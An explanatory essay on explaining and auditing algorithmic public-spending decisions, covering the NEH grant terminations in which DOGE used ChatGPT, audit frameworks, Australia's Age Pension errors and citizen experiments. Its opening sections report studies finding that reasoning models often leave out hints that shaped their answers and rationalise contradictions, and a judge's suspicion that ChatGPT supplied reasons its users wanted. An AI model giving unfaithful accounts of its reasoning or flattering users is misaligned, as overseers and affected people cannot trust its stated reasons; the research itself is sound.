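Suppose an agency uses a language model to score research proposals. One proposal gets 62 points, with the comment that its methods are clear. An analyst replaces the famous university in the application with an obscure one and changes nothing else. The score falls to 57, and the comment is now that the methods lack detail. Either comment could be sensible, so an applicant who received one of them could not tell that the university's name had changed the score by five points.

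### Tests of faithfulness

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test of whether models report their reasoning faithfully. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Accounts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long and careful explanation is not evidence of faithfulness.

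Iván Arcuschin and colleagues got much better results in the same year with a test that used no hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then separately asked the reverse. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. They put the rate of such rationalisation at 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but at only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that left out three-quarters of the hints, when it reasoned before answering. This test catches only reasons that lead to contradictory answers, so a model with a steady bias could do well on it.

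Faithfulness also seems to improve when a task is hard. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a version of the hint experiment in which the models had to do real work to use the hint. Their written reasoning showed that work in nearly every case, because the models could not do it without writing it down.

All these models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The effect of difficulty is more likely to last, since it depends on whether the model needs the text to reach its answer. If a model estimates the cost of a bridge in twenty steps, it probably needs to write the steps down, and an engineer can check them. A model can judge whether a two-sentence description relates to a topic without writing anything down first, so the reason it gives for that judgement deserves much less trust.

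### The humanities grants

American officials gave ChatGPT this second kind of task in March 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled the terminations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her judgment draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it shows in unusual detail where the reasons came from.

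The agency's staff first rated grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on how closely each related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few other subjects that the new president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Then two members of DOGE, a cost-cutting unit in the White House, took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to end among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters, or about 20 words.

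Several features of this set-up made a useful reason less likely. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had not read the applications or the expert reviews, and ChatGPT did not receive them either. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" meant that almost any connection could count. Fox also asked for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have been the basis for the answer unless he was using a version of ChatGPT that reasons before it replies.

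These are some of the projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI:

| Project | Reason given for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes | The industry influenced city officials |
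| An edition of surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans | The event significantly affected Black civil rights |

The reason about plastics summarizes the project fairly but has nothing to do with DEI, so anyone can reject it without knowing how ChatGPT works. The reason for the documentary has some connection with the answer and may even be faithful, but it caused the government more trouble in court than the obviously bad ones did.

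McMahon wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted grounds for ending grants, and had therefore supplied them. This is plausible, since language models often tilt their answers towards what a user seems to want, but nobody had run an experiment to test it.

ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature. It explained the no by saying that the second project "focuses on veterans", but so did the first. The two projects also differ in other ways, so the comparison proves little by itself. But Fox could easily have deleted the words "Chinese American" from the first description and asked again. If the answer had changed to no, he would have learned that those words had produced the yes, whatever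 reason ChatGPT had given.

### Reasons on the spreadsheet and reasons in the letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's sentences word for word into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale". He then sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He objected to some of the cuts, arguing that nothing justified cancelling a project whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. When lawyers later showed him some of the rationales, McDonald agreed that they did not support ending the grants.

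The recipients got different reasons. DOGE drafted the letters and sent them under McDonald's name. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, and that the agency was redirecting its money to support the president's agenda. DOGE had not checked whether any particular recipient had broken the terms of its grant, so a museum that contested its letter would have had to answer a charge that nobody had investigated. Idaho's notices were also inadequate, but they included a copy of the calculation.

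The reasons on the spreadsheet may also have been incomplete. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, of which 1,057 carried the DEI label and roughly 420 did not. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with as clean a slate as possible. McMahon found that DOGE had ended the 1,057 grants because of the label alone, but a "no" from ChatGPT would have given a grant little protection. Even a completely faithful account of how ChatGPT reached its answers would not have explained why the government wanted so few grants to survive.

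### An intermediary step

In court, the government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Fox had testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". That would have been a reasonable use of a language model if it had been true in practice. An agency with thousands of documents can use software for a rough first sort, and mistakes in the sort matter much less if somebody reads the files before deciding.

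McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense. Neither Fox nor the government could identify any grant that Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

She also refused to treat ChatGPT as a separate actor. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results, so the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes. She pointed out that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI could also blame the tool, but most of them accept their punishment. Her answer seems right for public spending generally, because nobody can hold a model accountable in the agency's place.

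### What the ruling rests on

The judgment is not a ruling on explainability. McMahon gave three grounds for it:

- *Free speech.* The government ended grants because of the viewpoints it thought the projects expressed, and because it associated them with the previous administration. The First Amendment forbids both.
- *Equal protection.* The government used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria for ending grants, in violation of the Fifth Amendment.
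- *Lack of statutory authority.* Congress gave power over these grants to the NEH's chairperson and gave DOGE none.

Better explanations from ChatGPT would not have saved the terminations, because none of these grounds depends on the quality of its explanations. McMahon held that it did not matter whether the DEI label was correct for a given project, because DOGE acted on the label either way. Some of the clearest explanations counted against the terminations. For the equal protection claim, she relied on hundreds of rationales that mentioned a race, a sex or another protected trait, and she treated them as showing why ChatGPT had answered yes.

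This is hard to reconcile with her suspicion that ChatGPT was making up reasons to please its users. Neither the sentence that mentions Black history nor the one about city officials proves that its subject produced the "yes". That objection is sound as a point about ChatGPT, but it does not help the government, because Fox had adopted the sentences as his own. He testified that he agreed with the rationale for the Colfax documentary, which in his words was "focused on a singular race". The courts can hold the government to a reason that an official copied and acted on, even if that reason had no part in producing the model's answer.

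McMahon did not decide the claim most closely related to explainability. The plaintiffs argued that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts can set aside agency actions on this ground. The agency must have examined the relevant data and given a satisfactory explanation, and courts judge its action on the reasons it relied on at the time.

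However, two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether district courts can hear this kind of claim about cancelled grants. The plaintiffs, including the Authors Guild, a writers' association, conceded that the orders appeared to rule out the claim, but preserved the issue for appeal. They had already won on their other claims, and winning this one would have gained them nothing more, so McMahon left it undecided until the Supreme Court rules on the merits. The judgment therefore leaves open whether 20 words from ChatGPT could count as a satisfactory explanation.

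The government has to withdraw the termination notices and may not end the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. The order does not require it to pay the money immediately, and recipients may have to sue in a different court to enforce payment. The NEH can still end a grant for lawful reasons that are specific to that grant.

### A tool for the budget office

The White House budget office has since shown interest in a tool that could do similar work across the government. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reports that a member of Congress asked the office's director, Russell Vought, at a 2026 hearing whether it was building AI to flag grants that do not fit the administration's agenda. Vought said it was working on technology, including AI, to get a wider view of what the government was doing. He said agencies would use it with his office, and that it was "certainly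 not to take the place of agency officials", who would make the decisions. He did not think the government had awarded a contract yet, and said it had not flagged any grants with such a tool.

The humanities case makes the promise that officials will decide less reassuring. McDonald was an agency official, his name was on the termination letters, and he testified that he had been "the final decider". For the promise to mean much, the deciding official would need the full application, time to read it and the power to keep a grant that the tool had flagged. The budget office could publish how many flagged grants officials chose to keep. A number close to zero would mean either that the tool was extremely accurate or that officials were not checking its results.

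Vought defended the aim itself by pointing out that every administration aligns spending with its own policies. Under the humanities judgment, the government may do this through lawful priorities for future awards, but it may not take back a grant because of the work's viewpoint. A tool that searched existing grants for disagreement with the president would run into that problem however well it explained its results.

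The Department of Labor already has a tool with a more modest purpose. FedScoop reports that the department's employment and training agency uses it to look for anomalies, delays and compliance problems in grant documents, and to compare performance reports with the original requirements of the award. The agency describes all the findings as advisory. Its staff are in a much better position than McDonald was. If the tool flags a grant and its stated reason is that the recipient trained 40 people when the award required 60, an official can check the two documents. The shortfall is a good reason to look into the grant, whether or not it caused the tool to flag it.

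### Checking reasons against the law

Software can do some of this checking too. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a "neuro-symbolic" system, which combines a language model with formal logic, to test whether the reason in a benefits notice is consistent with the law. They tried it on CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, which must send people a notice giving the legal basis for any decision to refuse, cut or end their benefits. The system checks only the notice, so it can be used whether a language model, a formula or a caseworker made the decision.

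OpenAI's o1, a language model, translates each provision of the CalFresh regulations into a logical rule with a fixed vocabulary, and the system stores each rule with a citation to its provision. The model then translates the reason in the notice into the same vocabulary. The system passes the rules, the translated reason, the facts of the case and the outcome to a solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a small group of conflicting rules, and the citations show which provisions they came from.

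One of the cases concerned a man in San Diego who lived alone. The county ended his benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The corresponding rule is

if gross income > the limit for the household's size, then the applicant is not eligible.

He had a monthly income of $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, which is above the example's limit of $2,082. The rule, the facts and the outcome are consistent, so the notice passes. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver found a contradiction and identified the provision on gross income.

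The solver was tested on 50 cases from California's published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. It ran each case twice, once with the real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. It gave the right result about 98 per cent of the time, and all its mistakes were in student status cases.

The system was less precise about which provision a faulty notice had broken. Its F1 score, which is 1 if it names the right provision and no others, ranged from 0.83 for citizenship down to 0.51 for income. The system consistently included the right provision, so the low scores probably come from naming extra ones. For instance, naming the right provision along with two wrong ones gives a score of 0.5, but would still save an appeals officer a lot of reading.

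The 98 per cent is much less impressive than it sounds, because reversed outcomes are far easier to catch than the mistakes that agencies are likely to make. A county is more likely to apply the wrong limit, count income that should be exempt or overlook an exception than to tell someone that he qualifies because his income is too high. The San Diego case involved two income limits, the ordinary one of $1,354 and the $2,082 in the example, which was for households in a special category. The man's income was above both. For somebody with $1,700 a month, the result would depend on which limit applied, and a solver given the wrong one would approve the wrong notice.

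The man complained that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. The notice passed the check without mentioning unemployment benefit. A reason can therefore be consistent with the law and still leave out the fact that the recipient wants to dispute.

The system can also pass a notice that denies benefits for a reason not found in the law. Suppose a county ended somebody's benefits because she owned a bicycle. If the income rule above were the only one in the system and her income were low, nothing would contradict the outcome "not eligible", and the notice would pass. To catch the error, the system would also need a rule that anyone who meets all the conditions *is* eligible, and that rule works only if the list of conditions and exceptions is complete. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their rules do not state the law completely, partly because welfare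 law contains discretionary judgements and exceptions that logic can't fully capture. And since o1 translates both the regulations and the notices, the system would not detect a misreading that affected both in the same way.

A simpler check would have revealed a problem with ending the humanities grants. If Fox had been required to cite a provision of the NEH's founding act for each of the 1,057 rationales, he would have found none that allowed a grant to be ended for a connection with DEI. Congress had told the agency to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture. The government would probably have cited a general regulation instead, as it did in court, which allows an agency to end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, "to the extent authorized by law". A solver could confirm that DOGE's reasons matched the administration's priorities, but a judge was needed to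 determine that the Constitution did not allow the government to end grants on that basis.

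## What auditors can check

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's solver cannot check the facts in a notice, but a public auditor can. Audit offices can usually demand an agency's files, data and payment records, including other people's records, which neither the mayor nor a recipient is allowed to see. They report to the legislature, so they tend to look at whole programmes rather than single awards.

Auditors test public spending for legality, regularity and value for money. *Legality* means that the law allowed the agency to spend the money and to decide in the way it did. *Regularity* means that each payment followed the rules and stayed within the sum and purpose that the legislature approved. *Value for money* means that the results justified the cost. Countries separate these tests differently. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, examines each year how ministers account for their spending,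 management and policy results, according to a speech by its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang (2021).

An explanation of the predicted need in the mayor's town would help the auditor with part of the regularity test. She could compare the €2,000 for each resident over eighty with the figure the ministry approved. But she would still have to check whether the act allowed the formula, whether the town has 1,200 such residents, whether the ministry actually paid €3.75 million, and whether the money improved anyone's care.

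### An audit in seven steps

Each step of an audit needs its own record. The agency has to create most of these records when it makes the decision, because it can't reliably reconstruct them once the auditors arrive.

| Step | What the auditor has to find out | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and purpose | Who had the power to decide, and what the model was for | The act, signed delegations, and a dated approval of the objective and the rule |
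| Data | Whether the records are accurate and complete | A copy of the data as used, their sources, and a list of what staff removed and why |
| Model version | Which calculation produced these amounts | The archived code and settings, and a log of changes and approvals |
| Results by group | Whom the model gets wrong | Test results for each group, from before and after launch |
| Overrides | Whether officials really decided | The model's output next to the final decision, with a name, time and reason |
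| Payments | Whether people received what the agency calculated | The calculated amounts and the payment ledger, linked by a reference number |
| Outcomes | What the money achieved | Measures chosen before launch, and figures for a comparable group or period |

An auditor has to check the data in both directions. If she picks some of the town's 1,200 elderly residents from the ministry's data and looks them up in the population register, she will find nothing wrong, because they all exist. The hundred people in the new care home are missing from the register itself. To find them, she has to start from another source, such as the list of licensed care homes, and check whether the homes' residents appear in the ministry's data. Idaho's discarded records would have needed a similar check.

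An auditor with the right data and model version can recalculate every grant. Recalculation gives stronger evidence than an explanation, because any difference from the agency's amount means somebody used other data, ran another version or changed the amount by hand. Global methods such as permutation importance can help her decide where to look first. Recalculation is harder with a language model, since the vendor may withdraw the version the agency used and the same prompt may produce a different answer. The agency therefore has to keep each prompt, document and full reply.

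Results by group matter because averages can hide errors. Suppose the ministry's predictions are 1 per cent too high for 80 lowland towns and 4 per cent too low for 20 mountain towns. The average error is zero, but the prediction for a mountain town that needs €5 million is €200,000 too low. *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, by the Norwegian audit office Riksrevisjonen, describes this kind of comparison between groups. It also describes changing one trait, such as gender, and running the model again, and why related facts, such as a person's type of education, make this difficult. Deleting gender from the data is not enough to make a model fair, because those related facts remain. Auditors also can't compare groups that the agency never recorded.

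Auditors can use the log of overrides to see whether human approval was a meaningful check on the AI. An official who approved 400 plans in an eight-hour day had an average of 72 seconds for each. If she changed none of them, the auditor should ask first whether she was allowed to change them, and then whether she had the files she needed to review them.

### What the guidance asks about explanations

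The best-known guidance is a white paper that the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote in 2020 and updated in 2023. In *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Germany's Bundesrechnungshof calls this guidance the first internationally agreed white paper on auditing AI algorithms. The guidance comes with a catalogue of audit questions and a tool for turning them into questionnaires.

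The white paper does not rule out models that are hard to explain. Beckstrom, one of the Norwegian contributors, writes in the summary *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that an agency should give clear reasons for its choice of model, particularly if the model is hard to explain. Auditors can test those reasons by training other models and comparing the results. This is a practical way to apply Cynthia Rudin's argument, because if a readable model does as well on the agency's own data, the agency has to say why it bought the opaque one. The UK's National Audit Office warns in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that developers often concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect transparency, fairness and compliance with the law.

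The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021. It groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with no separate heading for explainability. Under the framework, agencies should give outsiders information about a system's design, operation and limits, and document their monitoring so that others can trace what happened.

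Newer guidance differs on whether audits should cover explainability. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* accompanies a catalogue that the UK office produced with four of its earlier partners and Brazil. The catalogue covers six areas, from governance to the monitoring of live systems. Explainability is again not one of them, although it could come up under model development. Australia's 2025 technical standard for government AI has a section called *Enable AI auditing*, which lists explainability, bias and the ability to reproduce results among the checks that agencies should repeat throughout a system's life. The next section requires explanations suited to each use. The UK office has also written a *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* for the committees that oversee audit and risk in public bodies. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public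 bodies* reports that the guide presents explainability partly as a data problem, since weak data can damage it.

The Dutch auditors ask for the most on behalf of recipients. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the government had centred its algorithms on its own interests rather than those of private citizens. The Court wanted citizens to be able to understand how algorithms work and to know where to ask questions and object.

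An agency can score well on a demanding checklist even if it explains its decisions poorly. Riksrevisjonen's checklist has eight entries under transparency, and only one covers whether the algorithm is explainable and whether the agency tried to balance explainability against performance. The auditors score each entry 0, 0.5 or 1 and report the total as a percentage. An agency could therefore score 87.5 per cent for transparency with a model that nobody can explain, as long as it documented the model's purpose, design and test results well. It could also score well on explainability by producing SHAP charts that no recipient ever sees.

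### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch auditors used their 2021 framework to audit nine government algorithms, some simple and some complex, used for tasks ranging from finding the right address for a traffic fine to helping award housing benefit. Six failed to meet the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The risks included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithms' performance.

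The auditors found these problems by reading the agency's documents and interviewing its staff, not by explaining outputs. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work at the court, describe the method in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. Auditors rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and they count an ineffective safeguard as a high risk unless something else in the context reduces the risk. A failed audit therefore means that the agency could not show it had the algorithm under control. It does not establish that the agency paid anyone the wrong amount, and the three that passed may still have made mistakes.

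One agency, the Social Insurance Bank, stopped using its algorithm for assessing applications for personal budgets. The Court of Audit pointed out that this carried risks too, because officials had to do more by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The court has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that many agencies improved their records after an audit. They also report that one agency had a small team trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments. Some agencies offered citizens a dedicated tool that showed how the agency used personal data, while others had only general information on a website.

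Auditors elsewhere are often at an earlier stage. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices, carried out the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which examined how prepared governments were for AI rather than whether particular decisions were right. The main obstacles were a shortage of specialists and unresolved security problems, according to *In the public sector, ambitions for AI are hindered* (National Audit Office of Lithuania, 2026).

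### How the Age Pension errors came to light

Australia's Age Pension provides better evidence about which methods detect wrong payments. It cost A$62.2 billion in 2024–25 and had 2.67 million recipients. The software that applies the means test and calculates each pension is more than 40 years old and follows fixed rules, so it is more like Idaho's budget tool than like machine learning.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026) put incorrect payments between July 2021 and June 2024 at A$5 billion, made up of A$1.33 billion in underpayments and A$3.67 billion in overpayments. These figures come from sampling. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that pays the pension, re-examined the income, assets and relationships of 10,764 recipients and worked out what each should have received in a particular fortnight. About 30 per cent had received the wrong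 amount. The agency then scaled up the result:

estimated error = (money wrongly paid in the sample, in either direction ÷ all money paid in the sample) × total spending.

Over the three years, this was 3.03 per cent of A$165 billion. This figure is based on a sample, so the true total could plausibly be between A$4.31 billion and A$5.68 billion.

Recalculating pensions from the files would have missed most of these errors, because the files were wrong. In about nine out of ten cases, the recipient had left something out or reported it incorrectly, although many of these mistakes did not affect the pension. Assets and investment income accounted for 74 per cent of the money. If the savings balance in the file was wrong, an explanation of the pension would include the same wrong balance. Sending the explanation to the pensioner might still have helped with underpayments, since somebody who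 had spent half her savings would have a reason to correct the figure.

However, sampling missed a fault in the software. From about June 2010, the system left out the superannuation (retirement savings) of some people who moved to the Age Pension from another benefit, even though the agency already had the details. The agency learned of a case in May 2019 and thought it had fixed the problem that December, but similar cases kept appearing and the fault lasted until December 2022. It affected 175,032 people, with potential overpayments of A$37 million. The agency waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million.

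The fault cost about A$3 million a year, too little to show up in an estimated total with a sampling margin of error of around A$200 million either way in 2021–22. Someone who recalculated an affected pension by hand could have spotted it, but the agency's own review found that nobody independently checked the system's calculations on any significant scale. The agency trained staff to trust the system and gave them little training in doing the calculations themselves. It relied largely on complaints, which overpaid pensioners seldom make, and on concerns from front-line staff to discover such faults.

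Anyone recalculating pensions independently would also have needed the rules in writing. Services Australia told the Australian National Audit Office that no document listed the Age Pension rules built into its system, because they had been there for so long. The agency could explain a pension from the law or from the computer code, so it couldn't be sure that the two explanations agreed. It has accepted the auditors' recommendation to document the rules and check the automated results.

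Samples also have to be large enough to give a reliable accuracy rate. The Department of Veterans' Affairs, which pays the Age Pension to a few thousand veterans and their partners, completed 209 claims in one half-year, checked five and found three correct. That is an accuracy rate of 60 per cent, but one different result would have made it 40 or 80 per cent. The rate also depends on how an agency defines an error. Government News reported in *Service Australia rejects auditor's anti-bias recommendations* that an earlier audit found Services Australia's measure of "payment correctness" left out most incorrect payments, and that the agency rejected recommendations to remove the bias.

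The auditors had much less evidence on value for money. Under the law, the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for the policy, is meant to evaluate how its programmes affect recipients. The department instead measures how many people over pension age receive income support, which shows little about whether they can live on it. Services Australia checks that elderly pensioners overseas are still alive, which the government expected to save A$219 million over four years. The agency does not record how many deaths the checks uncover, so nobody can tell whether they have saved any money.

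### Registers and system cards

Auditors have to know a system exists before they can examine it. A public register is meant to solve this problem by listing the systems agencies use. British guidance on *AI governance* recommends recording each system's purpose, risks, data, owner and important dates, and notes that such a list is useful for audits.

In practice, registers of AI systems have large gaps. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports that Dutch auditors asked 70 government organisations about AI in 2024 and learned of 433 systems in current or past use. Only 5 per cent were in the official register, and the organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Many of the 433 were experiments, but 120 were in regular use. Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, the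 register would cover fewer than one in five of them.

Federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, published none for several years. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, from May 2026, reports that officials believed they had nothing to list for 2021 to 2023, although the SBA had adopted a machine-learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Staff had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency had an internal list of 21 uses but did not publish it. Officials could not explain why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

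The SBA (2026) finally published an inventory in March. It listed seven projects that had started in 2025, all at an early stage and so affecting almost nobody, but omitted the fraud model, which the agency had used on real loans. The SBA agreed to GAO's recommendation that it write down who is responsible for the inventory, and a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would require it to do so.

A register entry rarely contains enough to audit a system, so auditors also want fuller descriptions. A *model card* or *system card* is a developer's description of what a system is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist from the European Data Protection Board, begins with a model card and a map of the wider system. Auditors then look for where bias could enter and test for it.

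A vendor's card can't describe what an agency does with the product. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT, however thorough, could not have covered the prompt that Justin Fox wrote. That prompt mattered more to the humanities grants than anything in a vendor's tests. An agency that uses a general model for spending decisions needs to write its own card, covering the prompt, the documents it gives the model and how officials use the result.

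### Proof that the rule was followed

Good records might make explanations less necessary. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that an agency can prove much of what matters about its decisions without revealing its model or explaining the outputs. They wanted the agency to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that it fixed its rule in advance, applied the same rule to everyone, and can reproduce each result from the rule and the inputs.

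Suppose the ministry wants to keep its formula secret so that towns can't relabel their spending to get more money. Before it collects this year's data, it publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a string of characters computed from the formula and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the ministry has no practical way to find a different formula that fits it. After the ministry pays the grants, it gives the auditor the formula and the number. If she computes the same string, she knows the ministry did not adjust the formula after seeing which towns would lose. With another technique, a *zero-knowledge proof*, even the mayor could verify that the committed formula produces the town's grant from its figures, without seeing the formula.

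*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) discusses a less mathematical idea called reviewability. The agency documents its work and gives reviewers access to the system's logs so they can check whether the agency complied with the law. They can do this even if nobody can explain the model, and the paper treats auditability and explainability as separate properties.

For some decisions, such proof is better than an explanation. If an agency picks claims for inspection by lottery, the only explanation for an inspection is that the claim was drawn. The claimant needs to know that the draw was honest, and a commitment can help prove it. Such proof also weakens the argument that trade secrets prevent any outside check.

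A proof that the ministry followed its formula does not check the inputs, so it would not reveal the hundred missing residents. Such a proof can also be valid when the program itself is wrong. A commitment to the Age Pension software would have proved that the same program calculated every pension, including those that left out superannuation. Somebody had to compare the program with separately written rules to find that fault.

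Idaho's budget tool would also have passed a test of procedural regularity, since it used the same amounts for everyone and added them up correctly. Kroll and colleagues do not claim that procedural regularity makes a rule fair, and they discuss other tests, such as tests for discrimination. Some of those can be proved in the same way once somebody has defined them precisely, but no proof can show whether €2,000 pays for enough care for an eighty-year-old in a mountain village.

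## How people use the explanations they are given

An explanation achieves nothing until somebody reads and uses it, unlike a cryptographic proof that a ministry followed its formula, which is valid even if nobody reads it. Researchers have tested explanations for four results that are easy to confuse: whether people understand a system, trust it, can contest its decisions, and decide better with its help.

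Suppose a woman's care allowance falls because an assessor ticked the wrong box for mobility. A polite letter might leave her trusting the agency while the mistake stays in her file. A leaflet about the formula might help her understand how the agency calculates allowances, but she would need to see the assessor's answers to contest hers. If an official has to approve the new amount first, he needs to notice the wrong box before the letter goes out.

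Recipients and refused applicants mainly need to be able to contest decisions. Legislators need to understand the rule because they can change it, while officials and the auditors who check them are concerned with improving decisions. Trust matters mostly to the agency. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) cites research showing that people who see public procedures as fair are more likely to obey the law and cooperate. This benefits the government, but the person affected by a wrong decision gains nothing from trusting it.

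### What makes a letter seem fair

Most of the experiments with citizens measure trust or perceived fairness. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared giving people access to an algorithm with explaining its decision, using two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and they increased trust in the human decision-maker as well as in the algorithm. The effects differed between the two cases, so they may not apply to a cut in someone's benefits. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. The entry for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in FORRT's catalogue of replication studies records the outcome as mixed, because explanations increased trust again but access mattered too.

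Henning and Langenbach's own experiment is closer to public spending. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university place. For about half of the participants, an official had signed the letters, and for the rest the letters stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave no reason or one of four kinds of reason, and participants rated the decisions for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with a letter that gave no reason, the ratings rose by these amounts:

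| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| The agency followed the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule, and why this application failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Letters that gave reasons about the individual case helped most. They also reduced officials' advantage over computers to about 0.2 points, from about half a point or more with the other letters.

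The first row is worrying. Every public decision is supposed to follow the regulations, so a statement that the agency followed them gives the reader no information, yet it raised the ratings. When an official had decided on a university place, it did about as well as the individual reasons and better than stating the actual rule.

Even the letters with the highest ratings would not have been much use in an appeal. In the daycare case, the mother learned that the centres she had chosen were full, but not why other children had got the places, so she couldn't tell whether the agency had applied its rule correctly. The experiment didn't vary whether the decisions were right, so the ratings can't show whether people would have trusted a wrong decision less. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a similar result from two experiments on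 a police system. It suggests that people may trust a recommendation more when they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found no such benefit. They asked 929 people in Germany to enter their preferences for a kindergarten place, an allotment garden and two matters at work into what looked like an AI system shared with 40 others. The system used no AI and assigned good and bad results at random. Before seeing their result, one group saw a blank screen and another saw a short list of the factors that counted. A third group saw a description of the optimisation algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of other people's preferences.

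People who got the result they wanted rated the system far more favorably than those who didn't. They also rated the procedure as fairer, although both groups had gone through the same one. The explanations had no overall effect on ratings of the system, even among people who had lost.

The two German experiments may not conflict. The short list of factors resembles Henning and Langenbach's general rule, which had only a modest effect. Also, none of the explanations that Esch and colleagues used told people why their own request had failed. The effect of winning is a problem for an agency that judges its letters by a satisfaction survey, because its scores would rise whenever the legislature gave it more money.

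### What people understood

In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) tested in one-to-one sessions how well 30 people understood an Austrian algorithm. It would have sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work, which would have affected how much support each person got. The employment agency piloted it in 2018 but never put it into service, and has it on hold because of legal objections. All participants saw the same flowchart, which followed an invented job-seeker called Hannah. Ten read written notes on it, ten had a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked through an interactive version.

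The people who read the notes had the most trouble. One, a car mechanic, said he had not understood the formula, but later called one of its results fair because he had been "of the same opinion". Another mechanic, who had talked to the researcher, argued that the algorithm's score for one man was too low, and that the employee who accepted it had been even more unfair. Only the second mechanic gave reasons that someone could use in a complaint.

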